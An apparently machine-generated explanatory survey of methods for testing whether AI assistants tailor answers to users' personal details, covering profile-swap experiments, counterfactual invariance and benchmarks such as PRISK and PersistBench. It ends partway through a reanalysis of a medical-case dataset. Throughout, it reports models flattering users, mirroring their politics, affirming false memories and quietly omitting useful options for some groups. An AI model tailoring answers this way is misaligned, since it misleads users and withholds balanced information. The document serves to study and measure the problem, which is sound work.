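# Measuring whether a model's answer depended on a user's personal details

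## What it means for an answer to depend on the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude get information about their users from earlier conversations, standing instructions and the way a person writes. A user attribute is any personal detail, such as age, gender, occupation or political view, that the user stated or the assistant stored or inferred. Tailoring is any change in an answer that a user attribute causes, wanted or unwanted. It is hard to measure because a tailored answer looks like any other, and the user never sees the answer someone else would have got.

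Suppose an assistant stores a text profile of a tenant and inserts it into the model's input. One line reads "supports rent control". In a new chat, the tenant asks, "Does rent control lower rents?" When a user with no profile asks the same question, the model answers that rent control holds rents down for people already in controlled flats, but can also shrink the supply of rental housing and push rents up elsewhere. The tenant's answer is more favourable to rent control. It opens by describing rent control as an effective protection for tenants and leaves the supply problem to a clause near the end. Neither answer contains a false statement, and the tenant's never mentions the profile.

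The example is invented, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) ran a similar test in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*. They had personas tell ChatGPT their opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the Republican persona used the words "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. The results are suggestive at most, because the study used three accounts, one model and eight questions, and the researchers note that some of the variation is random.

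### How personal details reach an answer

Personal details reach the model most directly through the chat, as when the tenant writes "I rent, and my landlord has just raised the price" and the model reads it along with the question. A stored profile supplies them nearly as directly. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory failures, describes the simplest design, which many deployed assistants use. The assistant joins all the stored statements $M_u$ to the user's query $q$ in a single prompt, $p = [M_u \,\|\, q]$, and the model answers that prompt. Nothing in the prompt marks which statements should not affect the answer to a particular question.

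Users may not have written the profile or asked for one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, describes a background process that summarizes a user's past chats. Assistants can also fetch material when the user asks a question. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, says the possible sources include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, so a personal detail can change the evidence the model reads before it answers.

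Users can reveal personal details unintentionally, as when a first name suggests a gender, or a dialect or hobby suggests a group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a constructed conversation in which a male user discusses clothing design and the model, Gemma 2 9B, comes to treat him as a woman. Test results depend heavily on which cue is used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, signalling race and gender through names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels. It measured how far each cue shifted the answers from those given without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users under the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.66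 for the same group under different types of cue. A test that changes only the name in a profile is therefore poor evidence of how the user's dialect would affect the answer.

The last route bypasses the prompt by training part of the model on one person's data. Developers usually do this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The system in *Small Is Enough* (2026) rewrites text in a user's own style, and it trains and stores only that user's adapter. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) contrasts such methods with those that build a personalized prompt from the user's history. Because an adapter has no line of text to delete, comparing the answers given to the tenant and the stranger requires swapping the adapter.

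### Dependence, mention and appropriateness

Dependence, mention and appropriateness are easy to confuse. An answer depends on a user's attribute if the attribute has a causal effect on it, meaning that the answer would tend to be different if the attribute were different. An answer mentions the attribute if the attribute appears in its text. When the model cites the attribute as a reason, researchers call this verbalization. Appropriateness is a judgement about whether the attribute ought to bear on the question, and one can make it before the model answers.

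| Case | Depends on the attribute | Mentions it | Use is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant gets the warmer answer, with no reference to the profile | Yes | No | No |
| "As a supporter of rent control, you may wonder about this", followed by the stranger's answer | Not in substance | Yes | No |
| A vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and gets meatless ones, without comment | Yes | No | Yes |
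| A vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and gets the beef stew everyone gets | No | No | Yes |

These properties often coincide. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". The assistant names the camera, housing and flashes it has on record and recommends a trigger that fits them, and few people would object to that. But an answer can also mention details that aren't true of the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with plausible but false memories of the user and counted it as a failure when the model affirmed them. A personal detail may also influence an answer without being mentioned. ChatGPT can list the personal sources behind a response, but OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

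Judging whether an answer should depend on the user requires a standard from outside the model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with domain experts on a labelling policy for pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. A pair is "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either would do. They concede that the labels rest on value judgements that people could dispute. The rent-control question looks invariant as long as it is about an effect on rents. If the tenant had asked which campaign to join, it would be hard to call the profile irrelevant.

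### Sampling, and three different questions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The lower the temperature $T$, the more the draw favours the top-scoring tokens, and in the limit of zero the model always picks the highest-scoring one. At ordinary settings the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, so a prompt determines a distribution of answers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes personalization as a shift of the output distribution from generic responses to responses for a specific user.

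Comparing the tenant's answer with the stranger's therefore proves very little, since two strangers would also have got different answers. To account for this, a Princeton field audit had 160 American users put the same election questions to their own accounts twice with memory on and twice with it off (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The repeats show how much answers vary when the memory setting stays the same.

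"Did the answer depend on the user?" can then mean any of three things.

One question is whether a model tailors its answers on average, over many prompts and users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of this kind. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An average can also hide tailoring, because if a model describes rent control more favourably to its supporters and less favourably to its opponents, the two effects may cancel.

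One can instead ask whether the tenant's profile shifts the distribution of answers to this prompt. To test this, an investigator could draw a hundred answers with the profile and a hundred without it. If 70 of the answers with the profile open with the benefits, but only 40 of those without it do, the profile very probably shifted the distribution for this prompt, regardless of how the model answers other prompts.

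The tenant, though, probably wants to know whether this particular answer would have been different, which the two hundred samples are not enough to establish. Forty of the stranger's answers also opened with the benefits, so the tenant's answer might have done so anyway. Estimating the probability of that requires further assumptions about how the random draws would have carried over.

### Counterfactual invariance

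The question about distributions has a precise form. Take a template $T$ (a different quantity from the temperature) that combines some fixed content $C$, meaning the task and its context, with a value of the user attribute. Two values $a$ and $a'$ give two prompts, $x = T(C, a)$ and $x' = T(C, a')$. Let $Y$ be the model's randomly drawn answer and let $H(Y)$ be the content extracted from it. Demir and colleagues include in $H$ the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Write $P_x(h)$ for the probability that an answer drawn under prompt $x$ has the content $H(Y) = h$. The model is counterfactually invariant for this pair if every possible content is about equally likely under both prompts:

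$$P_x(h) \approx P_{x'}(h) \quad \text{for all } h.$$

Ideally, the two sides are equal for every value of the attribute. For the tenant, endorsements, caveats and warm phrasing would then appear equally often whether the profile contains "supports rent control", "opposes rent control" or neither.

Requiring the exact wordings of the answers to have equal distributions would guarantee that their contents do too, but this requirement is far too strict. An answer about a female patient may say "she can call tomorrow" where the answer about a male patient says "he can", and neither patient is worse served. The amount of rewording also doesn't track the amount of harm. Two answers can share almost no sentences and still give the same advice, while a single added "not" can reverse the advice and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

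The drawback is that somebody has to choose $H$, which, as Demir and colleagues point out, has no general form for open-ended text. The choice can decide the result. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that, in the Princeton audit, ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in just 2 of its 576 answers to questions about how to vote. An $H$ that records only endorsements could therefore show almost no effect of memory, even though the answers with memory differed significantly in structure. Similarly, in the rent-control example, an $H$ that records only whether the answer says rent control lowers rents could miss the warmth altogether.

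### What an investigator can see

A model converts each token of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Anyone who has the model's weights, as with Llama or Gemma, can read the activations and change them during a run to see whether the answer changes. A developer who reaches a model only through a programming interface cannot do this, but does control the model's instructions and context and can sample as many answers as the budget allows. Ordinary users of an app, and auditors working through their accounts, have the least access. They see the answers but usually not the full prompt, and switching memory off may not remove every personal influence from it. OpenAI, for example, says that limited safety-related uses of context continue in rare, high-risk situations.

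Access to a model's internals can reveal information that its answers don't show. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a user attribute from activations. They found that all three models they tested retained demographic details the user had stated, though some would not state those details when asked. But a detail can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. A probe that detects the tenant's politics shows that the model has the information, but not whether the model used it to answer the rent-control question.

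### Two kinds of sycophancy

Much of the worry about tailoring concerns sycophancy, a word that covers two behaviours that need different tests. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. If the tenant writes "Rent control lowers rents for everyone, doesn't it?" and the assistant says yes, it is agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the original example, the tenant asserted nothing, but the assistant adopted the tenant's viewpoint through its choice of emphasis.

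Agreement is easier to score than perspective, provided someone has first established whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so a model is not penalized for confirming a true claim. There is often no correct answer to score perspective against. Jain and colleagues asked the users themselves to rate how far political explanations reflected their views.

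Agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy also differed in that study, which used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people. In personal advice, memory profiles were associated with 45% more agreement sycophancy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. Perspective sycophancy rose only where the model could infer the user's politics accurately. Claude's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of participants, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. An experiment that supplies a vague or misleading profile could therefore miss perspective sycophancy.

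Sycophancy and tailoring overlap but are not the same. A model that praises every essay is sycophantic, but its praise is not tailored because it does not vary with the author. Tailoring is sycophantic when a user attribute moves the answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear and makes it less accurate or less balanced.

### Detecting tailoring and certifying its absence

To show that an assistant tailors its answers to the user, an investigator needs to find only one difference that is clearly larger than the variation among answers when nothing relevant has changed. Searching deliberately for such a difference is legitimate. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories leaking into answers and 97% for sycophancy. These results show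 that the failures exist, but not how often ordinary users encounter them, because the search selected for cases where models fail.

A certificate states, with explicit assumptions and a confidence level, that tailoring is absent or rarer than some rate. It therefore has to cover attributes, routes, questions and aspects of content that the investigator did not try. Even when only the questions vary, ruling out rare tailoring takes many of them. If tailoring affected one question in a hundred, a random sample of 300 questions would miss it about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), even with a test that never overlooked a tailored answer. Real tests do overlook some. One of the models that Demir and colleagues trained for invariance performed well on forced-choice fairness benchmarks but trailed substantially in free-form writing, where it added short demographic phrases to otherwise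 overlapping answers.

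## Experiments that change the user's profile and compare the answers

The most direct way to find out whether the tenant's profile mattered is a swap test, in which an investigator keeps the question fixed, changes, adds or removes a user attribute, and compares the answers. Because the investigator chooses which profile goes with which question, a difference larger than the noise floor (how much answers differ when nothing relevant has changed) must come from the change. How to interpret that difference depends on which conditions the investigator compared, and published experiments vary a good deal in this choice.

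### What each comparison isolates

An investigator can mark each answer to the rent-control question as favourable to rent control or not. Then $r(a)$ is the share of favourable answers when the model receives profile $a$, and $r(\varnothing)$ is the share when it receives no profile.

The simplest comparison, $r(a) - r(\varnothing)$, measures the combined effect of everything added with the profile, including the line about rent control, the other lines, the extra prompt length and any instruction to personalize. Replacing the tenant's profile with a landlord's gives $r(a) - r(a')$, which largely cancels out the effect of whatever the two profiles share. Changing only "supports rent control" to "opposes rent control" isolates the effect of that preference.

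Researchers can write a question in the voice of a particular persona, then supply that persona's profile, a different persona's, or none. Comparing the answers given with matched and mismatched profiles shows how much they depend on the profile fitting the person who asks. Researchers can also supply neutral text about as long as a profile, as a placebo. If it changes the answers as much as a profile does, the personal details are not the cause.

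Factorial designs combine two ingredients, usually a profile and a chat history, in all four ways: neither, profile only, history only, and both. They show whether the two effects add up. The interaction is

$$(r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{history}}) - (r_{\text{profile}} - r_{\text{neither}}),$$

which is the effect of the profile when there is a history, minus its effect when there is none. If it is zero, the effects simply add.

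### PRISK: profile and memory, apart and together

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran a factorial experiment on 13 models with a test set called PRISK. Each of its roughly 3,000 cases combines a user profile, some past conversations and a question. The profile has ten entries, including age, profession, economic status, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers drew some profiles from Reddit posts and generated others. An AI model wrote the past conversations, which had to be related to the question without helping to answer it. For instance, one case pairs a question about the causes of the French Revolution with a profile of a culinary professional and a memory that the user enjoyed the food in Paris.

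Each model answered with no personal context, with the profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. In the memory conditions, a routing step first checked whether the question needed memories. If it did, the system added the three most similar passages.

The experiment measured three risks. The first is irrelevant personalization, where the model brings personal details into its answer to an unrelated question. For example, when a retired police officer asked about GDP and GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly and then compared GDP to a city's crime statistics. The second is preference narrowing, where the model leaves out options that the user would have found useful. The third is sycophantic bias, which covers agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy. GPT-5.1 did most of the scoring. Each risk is scored from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a stronger effect.

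| Average over 13 models | No context | Profile only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant personal references | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Share of useful options included | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The top-left figure is so low because a model cannot cite details it never received. The other two rows are more informative, and in both, the profile did more harm than the memories. The models behind these averages also varied widely. With a profile, resistance to sycophancy was 64.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On questions with a fixed right answer, such as school mathematics, adding the profile did much less harm, lowering accuracy by at most 4.3%.

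To separate the effects of the profile and memory, Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 200 pairs of question and persona, each run under all four conditions. On the judge's five-point sycophancy scale, the profile lowered the score by 2.08 and memory lowered it by 0.56. If these effects had been additive, the two together would have lowered the score by 2.64, but the interaction was +0.33, so the combined drop was 2.31. The researchers conclude that the combination saturates the bias instead of amplifying it. This may be partly an artefact of the scale, because an answer that already scores the minimum of 1 with the profile alone cannot score lower when memory is added.

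### Why a no-profile condition matters

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 randomly chosen questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tested each with 20 different personas. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the personas drew a sycophantic answer. Only 5.5% were specific to a profile, meaning that at most a quarter of the personas drew one. The remaining 36.7% fell in between.

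This pattern is a trap for anyone who only swaps profiles. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 80% of the time to a nurse, 80% of the time to a builder and 20% of the time to a user with no profile. Swapping the nurse for the builder yields a difference of zero, and the investigator clears the model. The comparison with no profile yields 60 percentage points. In general, if $\bar r$ is the average rate over all the profiles tested, then

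$$r(a) - r(\varnothing) = [\,\bar r - r(\varnothing)\,] + [\,r(a) - \bar r\,].$$

The first bracket is the effect of having any profile at all, and the second is the effect specific to this profile. Swapping one profile for another gives $r(a) - r(a')$, in which the first bracket cancels.

Wang and colleagues also inverted the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A over B now favoured B over A. This reversed the direction of 94.8% of the answers. That result is compatible with the finding that only 5.5% of cases were specific to a profile, because the test with 20 personas measures whether an answer was sycophantic, while the inversion measures which side it favoured. A model that flatters supporters and opponents of rent control equally will get the same sycophancy score for both while telling them opposite things. So even with a suitable pair of profiles, a swap test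 can also fail if its outcome measure doesn't record which side the answer favoured.

The follow-up began with questions that had already produced sycophancy, so the 57.8% figure does not measure how common the behaviour is across ordinary questions. The paper also does not say whether the 20 personas shared the same preference on the matter in question. If they did, the result would show only that age, job and health make little difference once the preference is fixed, not that any profile is enough to produce sycophancy.

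### Real chats, mismatched profiles and the assistant's role

Evidence from real users suggests that any profile can change a model's answers, at least by making it agree with the user more. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. The models answered without context, with a participant's own chats, with a memory profile distilled from those chats, or with unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length. With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. That share rose by 45 points with a memory profile, as reported earlier, by 12 points with the participant's chats, and by 9 points with the unrelated conversations. For Llama 4 Scout, the participant's chats added 25 points and the unrelated conversations 15, although the researchers had to discard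 many of its contexts because the model produced gibberish.

Neither the participants' demographics nor how accurately the model judged their personality significantly predicted the rise. This is consistent with a general effect of having context. But the prompt with the memory profile also told the model to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the user's details. A further condition with the same instruction but a stranger's profile would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the user's details.

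By contrast, chat history alone made no significant difference to how closely political explanations matched participants' views. Participants' ratings of the match rose by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale, with each step up in how accurately the model guessed their politics. The content of the context mattered here, as it did when Wang's group inverted preferences. However, the study did not assign accuracy at random, so participants whose politics were easier to guess may differ in other ways.

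Bhattacharjee and colleagues did include strangers' profiles. Their 13 conditions combine a matched profile, a mismatched one (a stranger's) or none with conversations of about 32,000 tokens. Each of their 3,298 test messages invites agreement with a claim that a particular persona might make. The matched profile produced the 6.97-point rise described earlier, while a stranger's profile changed little. Without a profile, a persona's chat history raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the history belonged to someone else. A long exchange about science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points.

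The crossed design also shows that a profile has less effect when another conversation separates it from the question. When the science conversation came between the matched profile and the question, agreement was 2.42 points above the baseline. The conversation alone would have put agreement 1.45 points below the baseline, so the profile contributed $2.42 + 1.45 = 3.87$ points, a little over half its effect when placed directly before the question. Without the conversation-only condition, the estimate of the profile's effect would have been 2.42 points.

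In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) generated 500 user profiles. They drew ages, education levels, personality traits and other attributes at random, and had GPT-4o turn each set into a short self-description. Nine models answered with and without a randomly chosen profile, and were not told how to use it. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of answers and picked the one that was, for example, more emotionally validating. If the profiles had no effect, it would pick the personalized answer about half the time.

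In requests for personal advice, the personalized answer was judged more validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more tentative in 70.0%. It was judged more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%, so the models challenged the user's view of the problem more often when they had a persona to work from. In debates, where the model had already argued for a position and the user declared strong agreement or disagreement, the personalized answer was judged more open in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on the assistant's role. Personal details give the model grounds to diagnose the user's problem when it is advising, but a reason to accommodate the user when it is debating.

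I think the role explanation is plausible, but the experiments changed the measure along with the role.

In the advice tests, the judge assessed framing. In the debates, it looked for hedging words, questions and a lack of certainty, which is close to what the advice tests counted as tentativeness. Personas made the answers more tentative in both settings. Ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, used the firmer measure of whether the model abandoned its position. The persona alone made no significant difference to this. The model abandoned its position more often only when its opponent also argued from personal experience, which changes the argument as well as the information about the user.

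The same study has the cleanest placebo, a 136-word description of Washington, DC. In single-turn debates with Qwen3 235B, this description had no detectable effect on openness, but a sentence or two of demographics did. The judge picked the personalized answer as more open in 74.3% of comparisons when the user agreed and 83.5% when the user disagreed.

All four groups found that personal context tends to make models warmer or more agreeable, though not every model and not in every respect. They disagree on whether a stranger's profile is enough to have this effect, probably partly because they measured different outcomes. Bhattacharjee's group counted agreement with one specific claim, on which a stranger's profile has little bearing, while Kelley and Riedl compared tone. A forced choice between two answers also measures how consistently they differ rather than by how much, so a slight change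 in warmth could produce a figure of 70%.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash conflict more sharply on blame. Wang and colleagues used Reddit dilemmas in which the user was at fault. Without a profile, the model wrongly sided with the user 67.5% of the time, and adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5%. Kelley and Riedl used dilemmas from the same forum and found no significant change in how much responsibility the model assigned. Their personas lacked the emotional states and stated preferences in PRISK's profiles, and Kelley and Riedl had also rewritten the dilemmas in neutral language. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested whether it did.

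### Questions whose answers should not vary

Some benchmarks use questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's details, which avoids having to decide which changes are appropriate. PersistBench, the memory benchmark described earlier, mostly works this way. Pulipaka and colleagues checked that the stored memories were causing the failures. Replacing each question's memories with a randomly chosen set from another case cut leakage failures by a factor of 2 to 12, and disabling memory substantially reduced sycophancy. The benchmark's headline failure rates are high partly because a case counts as failed if any of three answers fails. A model that fails 30% of single tries would fail $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of cases.

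OP-Bench adds "baiting" questions, which only look personal. Hu and colleagues tested models on 1,700 items with and without memory systems, and adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. With a simple retrieval system, GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding needless personal references fell from 99.9 to 77.6 on plainly unrelated questions, but from 99.6 to 59.0 on baiting ones. A test that uses only plainly unrelated questions will therefore overstate how well a model avoids such references.

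### Tailoring by omission

The model could also have left the supply problem out of the tenant's answer without saying anything false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make omission a separate category in their grading scheme, between a neutral response and implicit validation. But to recognize an omission, a grader has to know what the answer could have contained.

For open-ended advice, Wang and colleagues build that list from the answers. They combine 50 personas with 100 questions, pool every option that appears in any answer to a question, and merge duplicates. An AI model then marks which options would be useful to each persona. Finally, they sample 20 answers for each pair of persona and question and check which useful options are missing.

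Let $E(c,u,q) = 1$ if option $c$ is useful to user $u$ but absent from the answer to question $q$, and 0 otherwise. The exclusion rate for a group of users is the average of $E$ over that group. For an attribute $k$ with value $a$, such as age under 23, the attribute exclusion rate is

$$\text{AER} = \text{ExcRate}(k = a) - \text{ExcRate}(k \neq a).$$

If answers omitted a useful option for 60% of young users and 20% of the others, the AER would be 0.4. On a question about side income, the models steered personas aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards freelance photography and selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest consulting to physically unwell personas.

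The paper goes too far in treating a large AER as evidence that the attribute causes the omission. The young personas differ from the older ones in profession, education and income as well as age, because the procedure for generating profiles deliberately keeps these consistent with one another. To isolate age, the researchers would have to change it and hold the other nine entries fixed. The AER can also understate the problem. If the AI model that marks options as useful has the same stereotype and rules out consulting for a sick person, leaving consulting out no longer counts as an omission.

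A model can still omit useful options when its answer shows no visible signs of personalization. In PRISK, the score for avoiding irrelevant references was still 95.4 with memory alone, but the share of useful options fell from 81.3% to 55.0%. The researchers also tried asking models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal context. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with profile and memory, this raised the score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. An auditor who searched the answers only for personal references would have judged the problem nearly solved.

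The missing options differ between men and women, which a general shift to shorter lists would not explain. Shorter lists are not always worse, since a model might name three suitable options and explain them properly instead of listing ten.

### Artificial profiles and fallible judges

Most of these experiments use invented people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their personas express preferences more uniformly and clearly than real users do, and that their effect sizes probably overstate the effects in ordinary use. PRISK's profiles fill in all ten entries, including mental health, whereas a deployed assistant might hold only a few scattered facts, so Wang and colleagues describe PRISK as a stress test. Kelley and Riedl drew traits independently, which produced some unlikely combinations.

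The study based on real chats reported some of the largest increases, so artificial profiles cannot be the whole explanation. That conclusion holds even though the participants were all students at American colleges and the memory profiles came from a simple extraction method that commercial systems may have improved on.

The AI judges are a more serious worry. Suppose a judge flags a fraction $s$ of the answers that are truly sycophantic and a fraction $f$ of those that are not. If the true rate of sycophancy is $p$, the judge reports

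$$f + (s - f)\,p.$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same in every condition, the judge's errors shrink the differences between conditions. With $s = 0.85$ and $f = 0.15$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14. This makes a swap test less sensitive but does not create a false effect. A false effect can appear if the profile changes the judge's errors. For example, if the judge also reads the profile and wrongly finds traces of it in more answers, $f$ might rise from 0.15 to 0.30. The measured rate of sycophancy would then rise by 15 points even for a model that is never sycophantic.

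PRISK is vulnerable to this problem. Its judge receives the user's preference and looks for a shift towards it relative to a generic answer. One flagged answer went to a user who was dismissive of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's views. It called Feyerabend's influence significant but contentious and described him as a "radical provocateur". A user with no stated view might well have received the same description. The rubric also gives the worst score to any answer that explicitly mentions the preference, so a balanced answer that mentions it in the opening line can score as badly as a slanted one.

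With no context, and so no user preference to follow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0 for resistance to sycophancy and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1, while most other models scored above 99. These low scores can't measure tailoring to a preference the models hadn't received. They could come from random differences between answers, or from a judge that reads the preference into them. Something did change when the profile was added, because the two models' scores fell to 1.2 and 0.9.

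A second PRISK judge saw each answer without the generic one and decided whether a preference had shaped it. When GPT-5.4-mini had a profile, this judge attributed only about 2% of answers to the user's details, although the comparison-based score had dropped from 99.5 to 64.6. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of implicit influence that can't be seen in a single answer, but false alarms by the first judge would produce the same pattern.

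In the human check, six annotators reviewed 102 records and endorsed the sycophancy judge's verdicts 84.8% of the time on average. This does not establish that the verdicts are reliable, because the annotators assessed each score together with the judge's written rationale, and people who read a plausible justification first are more likely to agree with a verdict than people who label the answers blind.

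The other groups' checks are stronger in some respects. Jain and colleagues gave their judge a narrower task, deciding whether an answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues works from prior annotations of whether each claim is valid, and it matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples. However, the labellers were three of the paper's authors, and in the personalization experiment the grading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also marked its own answers. Kelley and Riedl randomized the order of the two answers and kept their lengths similar, because AI judges tend to favour the first or longer answer. Pulipaka and colleagues found that human and automated rankings of eight models largely agreed, which supports the ranking more than the failure rates.

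A simple control would test directly for the most damaging error. An investigator could generate two answers without any profile, label one as personalized, and give both to the judge along with a user's preference. If the judge reports more slant towards that preference than it does towards the opposite one, the excess comes from the judge.

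## Separating the effect of the user from ordinary variation

Even with a perfect judge, a difference between the answers given to the tenant and the stranger would not prove tailoring, because random sampling alone could have produced it. Changing "supports rent control" to "opposes rent control" also changes the prompt's wording, which can affect answers apart from what it says about the user. An investigator needs a baseline for how much answers vary from each of these sources alone.

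### Running the same prompt twice

Repeating an unchanged prompt measures how much a model's answers vary through random sampling. The answers can differ even at temperature zero, which should remove this randomness. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, on a five-level scale. They sent 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero, and the two ratings differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%.

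Young and Matthews ran this check on only one model, and their other results suggest that random variation is far higher for some of the others. In one condition, they removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should have made the versions identical. Gemini's ratings still differed in 0.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1's in 11.9% and Nemotron 3 Super's in 63.5%. They had set 5% as the limit of random variation for every model. For DeepSeek and Nemotron, a rate of changed ratings above 5% is therefore weak evidence that gender mattered.

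Ordinary variation can also depend on how an investigator accesses the model. Swapping a patient's name and gender together changed 11.7% of Gemini's ratings, but swapping only the gender changed 19.2% and swapping only the name changed 18.5%. It would be odd for one swap to change more ratings than both together. The researchers ran the single swaps through a different hosting service from the combined swap, which may explain much of the discrepancy.

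### Every edit changes the wording too

A prompt can convey that a patient is a woman through a pronoun, a name or the word "female". Each option also changes the text in ways unrelated to gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles the factor of interest with other changes. If different versions of the edit have different effects, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Tonneau and colleagues found large differences of this kind between demographic cues.

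Yang and colleagues compare each attribute edit with a harmless edit of similar size. They measure the share of tokens the attribute edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original text while changing a similar share. In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changes a single token, and the matching paraphrase turns "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache". The sizes need to match because heavier paraphrasing changes answers more often. When asked whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases after the lightest paraphrases, which altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% after the heaviest, which altered 60%.

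One experiment used 919 multiple-choice medical questions for which the patient's gender was clinically irrelevant. Swapping the gender changed the answer of a small DeepSeek-R1 model (8 billion parameters) on 14.9% of the questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it on 14.1%.

That is about 137 changed answers against 130, a gap of 7. If the two counts were independent, the standard deviation of the gap would be

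$$\sqrt{919 \times 0.149 \times 0.851 + 919 \times 0.141 \times 0.859} \approx 15.$$

The observed gap is less than half a standard deviation. If the two edits were equally disruptive, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about a third of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. Yang and colleagues' own test, which pairs the two results for each question, gives a p-value of 27%.

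The two edits may have changed the answers to different questions, so wording didn't necessarily cause 130 of the 137 changes. Gender may also have had an effect, because by the same rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 fewer changes with the gender swap to 37 more. The swap could therefore have raised the share of changed answers by as much as 4 percentage points. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, or about 68 against 55, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model changed fewer of its answers under both edits, which makes a small excess easier to detect.

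### Redoing an earlier study

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that changes of gender and writing style had more effect on models than on human experts. For each case, two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty, or added colourful language such as exclamations. Applying five measures of difference to each combination of edit, question and model made $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 120$ tests.

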